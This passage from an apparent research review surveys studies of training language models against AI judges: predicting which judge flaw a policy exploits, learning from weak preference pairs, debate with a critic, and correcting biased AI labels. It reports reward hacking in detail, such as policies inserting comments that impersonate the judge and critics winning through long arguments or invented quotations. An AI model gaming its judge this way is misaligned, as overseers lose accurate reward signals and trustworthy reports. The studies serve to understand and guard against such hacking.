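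Most of that shortfall came from one combination, Qwen on the TriviaQA dataset, where the vote lost 3.4 points. This policy was overconfident: when 20 to 25 of its 32 samples agreed, the shared answer was right only 47% of the time, so the vote often rewarded wrong answers. Requiring 27 samples to agree fixed the problem, but choosing that threshold requires a small set of gold labels. Better judges still beat the vote, by 2.0 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 3.1 points for a judge that was given the right answer.

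All of these results concern short factual answers. When the experiment was repeated on a task about declining requests, the judges' rejections did not concentrate on any category, so we don't know whether the effect occurs there. The penalty for drift may also have limited the damage. In two runs without it, training against a lenient judge cut the Llama policy's accuracy from 75% to 39%.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

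Some judges accept answers that contain no solution at all, such as a bare claim to be correct. Testing a judge can reveal many such flaws, but not which one a policy will learn to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) proposes a way to predict this before training. For each kind of bad answer, it multiplies how often the policy produces it by how often the judge accepts it. The product, called exposure, shows how often training will reward that kind of answer at the start.

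Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. A flaw that appears in 2% of them and wins approval 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A flaw that appears in 0.5% and wins approval 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the first flaw sooner because it appears more often, even though the judge approves the second at a higher rate.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges that checked its answers to mathematics problems against the correct ones. They first fine-tuned the policy on data that contained 14 known flaws at different rates. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy began to exploit a flaw within 300 steps. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest production rate in only 2.

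Ten further runs tested predictions that the researchers had recorded in advance. In six of them, the fine-tuning data contained two flaws, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the model would exploit every time, and also predicted roughly when the exploitation would start. In the other four runs, a rule blocked one flaw, and exposure correctly predicted the next one in three of them.

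Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, those the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group of eight, an accepted response gets a training weight of

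√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) ).

The judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems, which gave each accepted response a weight of 1.9, compared with about 64% and a weight of 0.7 on easy ones. A flawed response that the judges accepted therefore had a much larger effect on the policy when there were few good answers.

A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge was more accurate than the model it was built from, at 97.9% against 93.3%, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. Wang had found that more accurate judges were less deeply fooled, but the two studies examine different kinds of error. Being better at telling correct solutions from fluent wrong ones should help a judge reject fluent wrong solutions, but it may not help with text that isn't a solution.

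Methods for predicting how badly a policy will fool a judge are less developed. Wang chose the most promising of eight measures using one set of pairings, then tested it on three new judges. It ordered only two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC, a simpler measure, ordered all three correctly. A random ranking would get all three right one time in six, so the test was too small to favour either measure.

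Exposure also has limits. It predicts only the first flaw, which in several runs was later replaced by another that the judge accepted more readily. Lyu and colleagues also had to plant the flaws. The original policy produced any of the 14 in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, and in the runs without planted flaws it exploited none within 300 steps. A larger policy might find flaws that nobody has listed, and exposure can't be calculated for those.

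## Can a judge no better than the model still teach it?

Models can often recognise a good answer more reliably than they can write one, which is called a positive generation-verification gap. Labelling a preference requires even less, because the judge only has to pick the better of two responses. Both responses can be worse than what the model in training would write.

### Learning from two weak answers

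Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a preference pair can teach a model through the difference in quality between its two responses (the delta), even if the preferred response is poor. They first tested this on an easily counted trait, the number of bold section headings in a response. The model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote an average of 5.9 headings before training.

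| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

Imitation moved the model toward the examples, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the two responses in each pair, and far beyond either one. With 81 headings, nearly every word was a heading. The pairs didn't specify how far to move the model in that direction.

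A more realistic experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. For every prompt, a small model wrote the preferred response and an even smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one. No judge evaluated either response. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Average of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Tülu's average after DPO |
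|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs, graded by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

The original pairs came from much larger models, such as Llama-3.1-70B, and grading with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. The best of the cheap datasets matched the original pairs.

The weak models were less uniformly weak than their averages suggest. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1% on the MATH benchmark, about twice Tülu's 31.2%, so some of the gain may come from a stronger model teaching a weaker one. The pairs from the two smallest Qwen models give cleaner evidence. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model scored 66.2% and Tülu scored 76.0%, yet training Tülu on the 1.5B model's responses raised its score to 79.8%.

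The oracle here was the rule that the larger model's response wins. It agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B. When Geng and colleagues relabelled those pairs with GPT-4o, Tülu's average was 62.9, slightly lower than with the rule. A crude oracle may therefore be good enough when the two responses usually differ a lot in quality.

Geng and colleagues built 21 preference datasets from the responses of seven sizes of Qwen and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Tülu's results improved as the average score difference between preferred and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Tülu got worse when trained on the two datasets that preferred the 72B model's responses to the 32B or 14B model's. During this training, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell, which DPO's loss allows. Geng and colleagues suspect that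 this was particularly harmful because even the rejected responses were much better than Tülu's own.

Models that had already finished post-training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model from the same family, and its average over eight benchmarks rose only from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, so it mattered which response was labeled as preferred. A developer of the strongest models, who has only weaker models to compare against, is closer to this case than to Tülu's.

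### How two bad teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. The student answers "yes" to an input when a weighted sum of its features is positive. Its weights form a direction θ₀, and the right answers follow from a true direction θ*. With inputs spread evenly in all directions, accuracy depends only on the angle between the two:

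accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°.

Two teachers label each input, a better one with direction θ_c and a worse one with direction θ_r. Training makes the better teacher's label more probable and the worse teacher's label less probable. When the teachers give the same label, the two effects cancel. On average, each step therefore moves the student along θ_c − θ_r, with both directions scaled to length one.

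Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with θ*. The better teacher has the larger cosine, so θ_c − θ_r always points partly toward the truth, however inaccurate both teachers are. For a student of length one, the cosine starts to change at the rate

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ × overlap.

An error is the part of a direction perpendicular to the truth, and the overlap measures how closely the errors in θ_c − θ_r line up with the student's. In a high-dimensional space, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is usually close to zero and κ is positive. The theorem guarantees an improvement of order κ² if training stops at the right time.

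Suppose the student is 85.6% accurate (α₀ = 0.9) and the teachers are 66.7% and 59.7% accurate (cosines of 0.5 and 0.3). With no overlap, κ is 0.2 × 0.19, or 0.038, and the student improves at first. How much it improves depends on whether the teachers make the same mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, θ_c − θ_r contains both sets, and the student's accuracy rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point before falling toward 55% with further training. If their errors point in the same direction, they mostly cancel, and the student can reach 90.0%.

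This might help explain why pairing two models from the same family worked for Tülu, since they probably share many mistakes. But the theorem covers yes-or-no labels from a simple model, not text.

### Turning weak labels into a better judge

In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied a related question under the name weak-to-strong generalisation. A strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, and the hope is that it picks up the task without the weak model's mistakes. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

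PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same student after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues later applied this to preferences. Their main task was to predict which of two chat responses people had preferred, so a successful student becomes a better judge than its teacher. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

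Several of the agents' methods used the weak labels mainly to locate something the strong model already represented. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activations, without using labels, for a direction that separated the two sides of a comparison. It used the weak labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "better", then concentrated training on examples where the direction and the weak labels agreed. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, discarded the half of the training examples whose weak labels fitted the student's representations worst.

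The agents could submit predictions for scoring against the correct labels as often as they liked, so those labels guided the search even though no student trained on them. The best method also worked on judging mathematics and code, but another worked only on mathematics. Wen and colleagues then tried a method that had earlier scored 0.78, this time on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data. Accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The untrained model's own preferences between the responses were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would have helped, but they had not tried one.

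### Giving the judge a critic

A judge can also get help from the model it supervises. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that score and soon surpassed it.

In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward, r, was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, a critic first argued against the solution, and the judge then read both the solution and the critique. The critic's reward was 1 − r, so it gained whenever the solver lost. One model played both solver and critic and trained on both roles.

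| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic raised the baseline's peak by 2.1 points and the answer key raised it by 4.7, so debate recovered 45% of the gap. That figure excludes what the judge achieved alone. Measured from the judge's own score of 66.7%, training with the answer key gained 10.6 points. Training with the judge alone gained 5.9 points, or 56% as much, and adding a critic brought this to 76%. A judge can therefore teach a policy to solve problems that the judge gets wrong.

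Without a critic, the policy got worse after its peak. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Writing out its reasoning protected the judge no better than it had protected the reasoning judges described earlier. Its written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as it came to accept the policy's claims. A developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training, which Kenton and colleagues consider more important than the extra two points. This result may not carry over to tasks outside mathematics, because in mathematics a critic can point to a definite mistake.

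The critic needed a word limit because it, too, could fool the judge. In early runs without one, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, since the judge favoured long arguments. A critic that always wins gives the solver nothing to learn from, because right and wrong solutions get the same reward. Penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50 to 150 words restored the balance between critic and solver. At 150 words, the critic started using bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the solver again. Short critiques also leave little room to explain a subtle error.

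Instructions did not make the critic honest. Kenton and colleagues told one version to confirm correct solutions and another to attack every solution as strongly as possible, but training produced the same fault-finding behaviour in both. They also used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. That critic improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to classify solutions when trained to do that instead, so the difficulty seems to be persuading the judge.

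One experiment weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts then deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and slowest when the solver could also reply to the critic. With that reply, accuracy was nearly the same as with the standard judge and a critic. The reply made no difference for the standard judge. The arguments were less encouraging, because the critic often invented quotations from the solution and the solver answered with capital letters and accusations.

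In one of their side experiments, asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions, as a preference oracle does, led to faster hacking than showing it one solution, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. Comparing two solutions may be easier than grading one, but when both are wrong, the judge can choose by style.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with less success. By Kenton and colleagues' account, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and judge hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the set-up. The policy could already solve most of its problems, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by cutting its reasoning to 768 tokens. No experiment has tested this explanation. The two studies may also disagree less than it seems, since Kenton and colleagues' own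 critics dominated the game until the word limit stopped them. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training without such limits to produce judge hacking by default.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

A developer with a small budget for human labels can spend it on measuring the judge's bias. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, combine a large set of AI-labelled pairs with a small set that both people and the judge have labelled. Their method, debiased DPO (DDPO), minimises

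loss on the AI-labelled pairs − [ loss on the human-labelled pairs with the judge's labels − loss on the same pairs with the human labels ].

The bracket estimates how much the judge's labels distort the loss. Suppose the judge prefers the longer of two answers 80% of the time in both the large and small sets, while people prefer it 60% of the time in the small set. The correction then subtracts 20 points from the judge's rate in the large set, which recovers the human rate of 60%.

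With N AI labels and n human ones, Xia and colleagues prove that the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best by at most order

( 1 / (βε) ) × [ √(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights) ].

Here ν is the rate at which the judge and the human labels disagree, v measures the complexity of the set of policies, and β is DPO's penalty for drift. The weights adjust for human-labelled responses that came from a different model. ε is a lower limit on those weights and on the probability of any response under the reference policy. For long responses ε is tiny, so the bound is of little use for estimating the size of a real language model's error.

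Its second term suggests that the number of human labels needed shrinks in proportion to ν. The reduction is smaller in a simple case where people split evenly between two answers and the judge errs equally often in each direction. One human label then has a variance of 0.25, and the difference between the judge's label and the human one has a variance of ν. If the judge disagrees with people 10% of the time, the corrected estimate needs 40% as many human labels as an estimate that ignores the judge. At 25% disagreement it needs the same number, and at 40% it needs 60% more.

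That last figure matters because Xia and colleagues simulated the judge in most of their tests by flipping 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct labels on a fifth of the pairs. On a task of writing positive film reviews, DDPO beat the starting model 93.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% for ordinary DPO on the same mixed labels and 96.1% for DPO on entirely correct labels. They did not report results for DPO on the correct fifth alone, so the simulated judge's labels may have contributed little. Random flips also add noise rather than the systematic bias that DDPO is designed to remove.

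A more realistic test used Qwen3-1.7B as the judge and the larger Qwen3-30B in place of people. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs. DDPO's win rate was 79.1%, compared with 72.3% for the mixed labels and 83.7% when all the labels came from the larger model. The larger model also judged the final responses, so these figures measure agreement with it, not with people.

Xia and colleagues' second method, DIPO, corrects the policy's estimated win rate instead of the DPO loss and does not assume Bradley-Terry preferences. Its guarantee contains the judge's error multiplied by the error in the weights, so this term stays small if either error is small. But the weights now depend on the ratio of each human-labelled response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the model that wrote it. Ye and colleagues' average divergence of 456 between two chat models implies typical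 ratios of around e⁴⁵⁶. The theory assumes moderate ratios, and the practical algorithm clips extreme ones.

### Accepting some bias

Removing all the bias has a price. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that any correction of this unbiased kind leaves a squared error of at least S/n in each training step, however many AI labels the developer adds. Here n is the number of human labels in the step, and S is the part of the variation in their gradients that the judge's labels can't predict. (A gradient is the direction in which an example pushes the model's parameters.)

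ABC-Align mixes three average gradients:

(1 − a − b) × (judge's labels on the human-labelled pairs) + a × (human labels on the same pairs) + b × (judge's labels on the remaining pairs).

With a = 1, the estimate is unbiased. With a = 0 and b = 1, it relies on the judge alone. If the judge's labels shift the average gradient by a distance B, a bias of (1 − a)B remains. Given unlimited AI labels, the best choice and its squared error are

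a = B² / ( B² + S/n ), error = a × S/n.

With S = 1 and n = 100, the unbiased methods have an error of at least 0.01. If B is 0.05, the best a is 0.2 and the error falls to 0.002. If B is 0.3, the best a is 0.9 and the error is 0.009, hardly an improvement. With 10,000 human labels, the best a is 0.96 even when B is 0.05. The judge therefore helps most when its bias is small and human labels are scarce. Nobody knows B in advance, so the algorithm adjusts a and b during training by comparing two halves of each human-labelled batch.

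Frankel and colleagues trained reward models with human labels on 5% of the data and labels from smaller reward models on the rest:

| Judge's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels mixed | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The figures are accuracy on held-out pairs. ABC-Align scored highest in every row. In the last row, it gained five points with a judge that agrees with people half the time, which is puzzling because such a judge seems to have nothing to teach. ABC-Align also did better with the 74% judge than with the 82% one. Something other than the judge's agreement with people probably contributed, and the paper doesn't explain what.

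Frankel and colleagues also tested correctness by training Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics, with a trusted answer check on 5% of prompts and a noisy reward model on the rest. ABC-Align reached 72.1% on held-out GSM8K problems, about two points more than the unbiased correction.

Both papers' methods need accurate human labels on a representative sample of pairs, and the judge's labels on the same pairs. A small random sample can still miss a narrow bias. Only 17 of the 750 training questions in Yue and Vance's experiment asked for the capital of a former state, so human labels on a random 5% would include about one of them. The correction would then depend almost entirely on whether that question was in the sample. ABC-Align also, by design, gives such labels less weight when its overall estimate of the bias is small.

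### When judging is the hard part

On some tasks, even experts find it hard to recognise the better response. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

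Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion. The benchmark keeps only confident judgements in which the scores differ by at least two points, and limits how often any proposal can appear. This leaves 92 pairs, on which other researchers agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

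The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, only narrowly better than chance on so few pairs. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. The other models' scores were close enough to chance that guessing could explain them, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

A developer could still train on Fable 5's labels by collecting 25 times as many if its mistakes were random flips, but they don't look random. Changing the order of the proposals moved some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, though averaging over both orders can correct this. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though they were instructed not to.

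That second bias matters for training because an oracle normally compares two responses to the same prompt. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. Eighteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but a policy trained on such labels could learn to write worse proposals. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points, so part of the problem may be easy to fix.

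Human labels could in principle correct the rest, but reliable ones are slow to collect here. Four researchers each spent two and a half hours, including discussions, on every group of five questions. The 45 questions took 90 hours of expert time in total and yielded 92 usable pairs.
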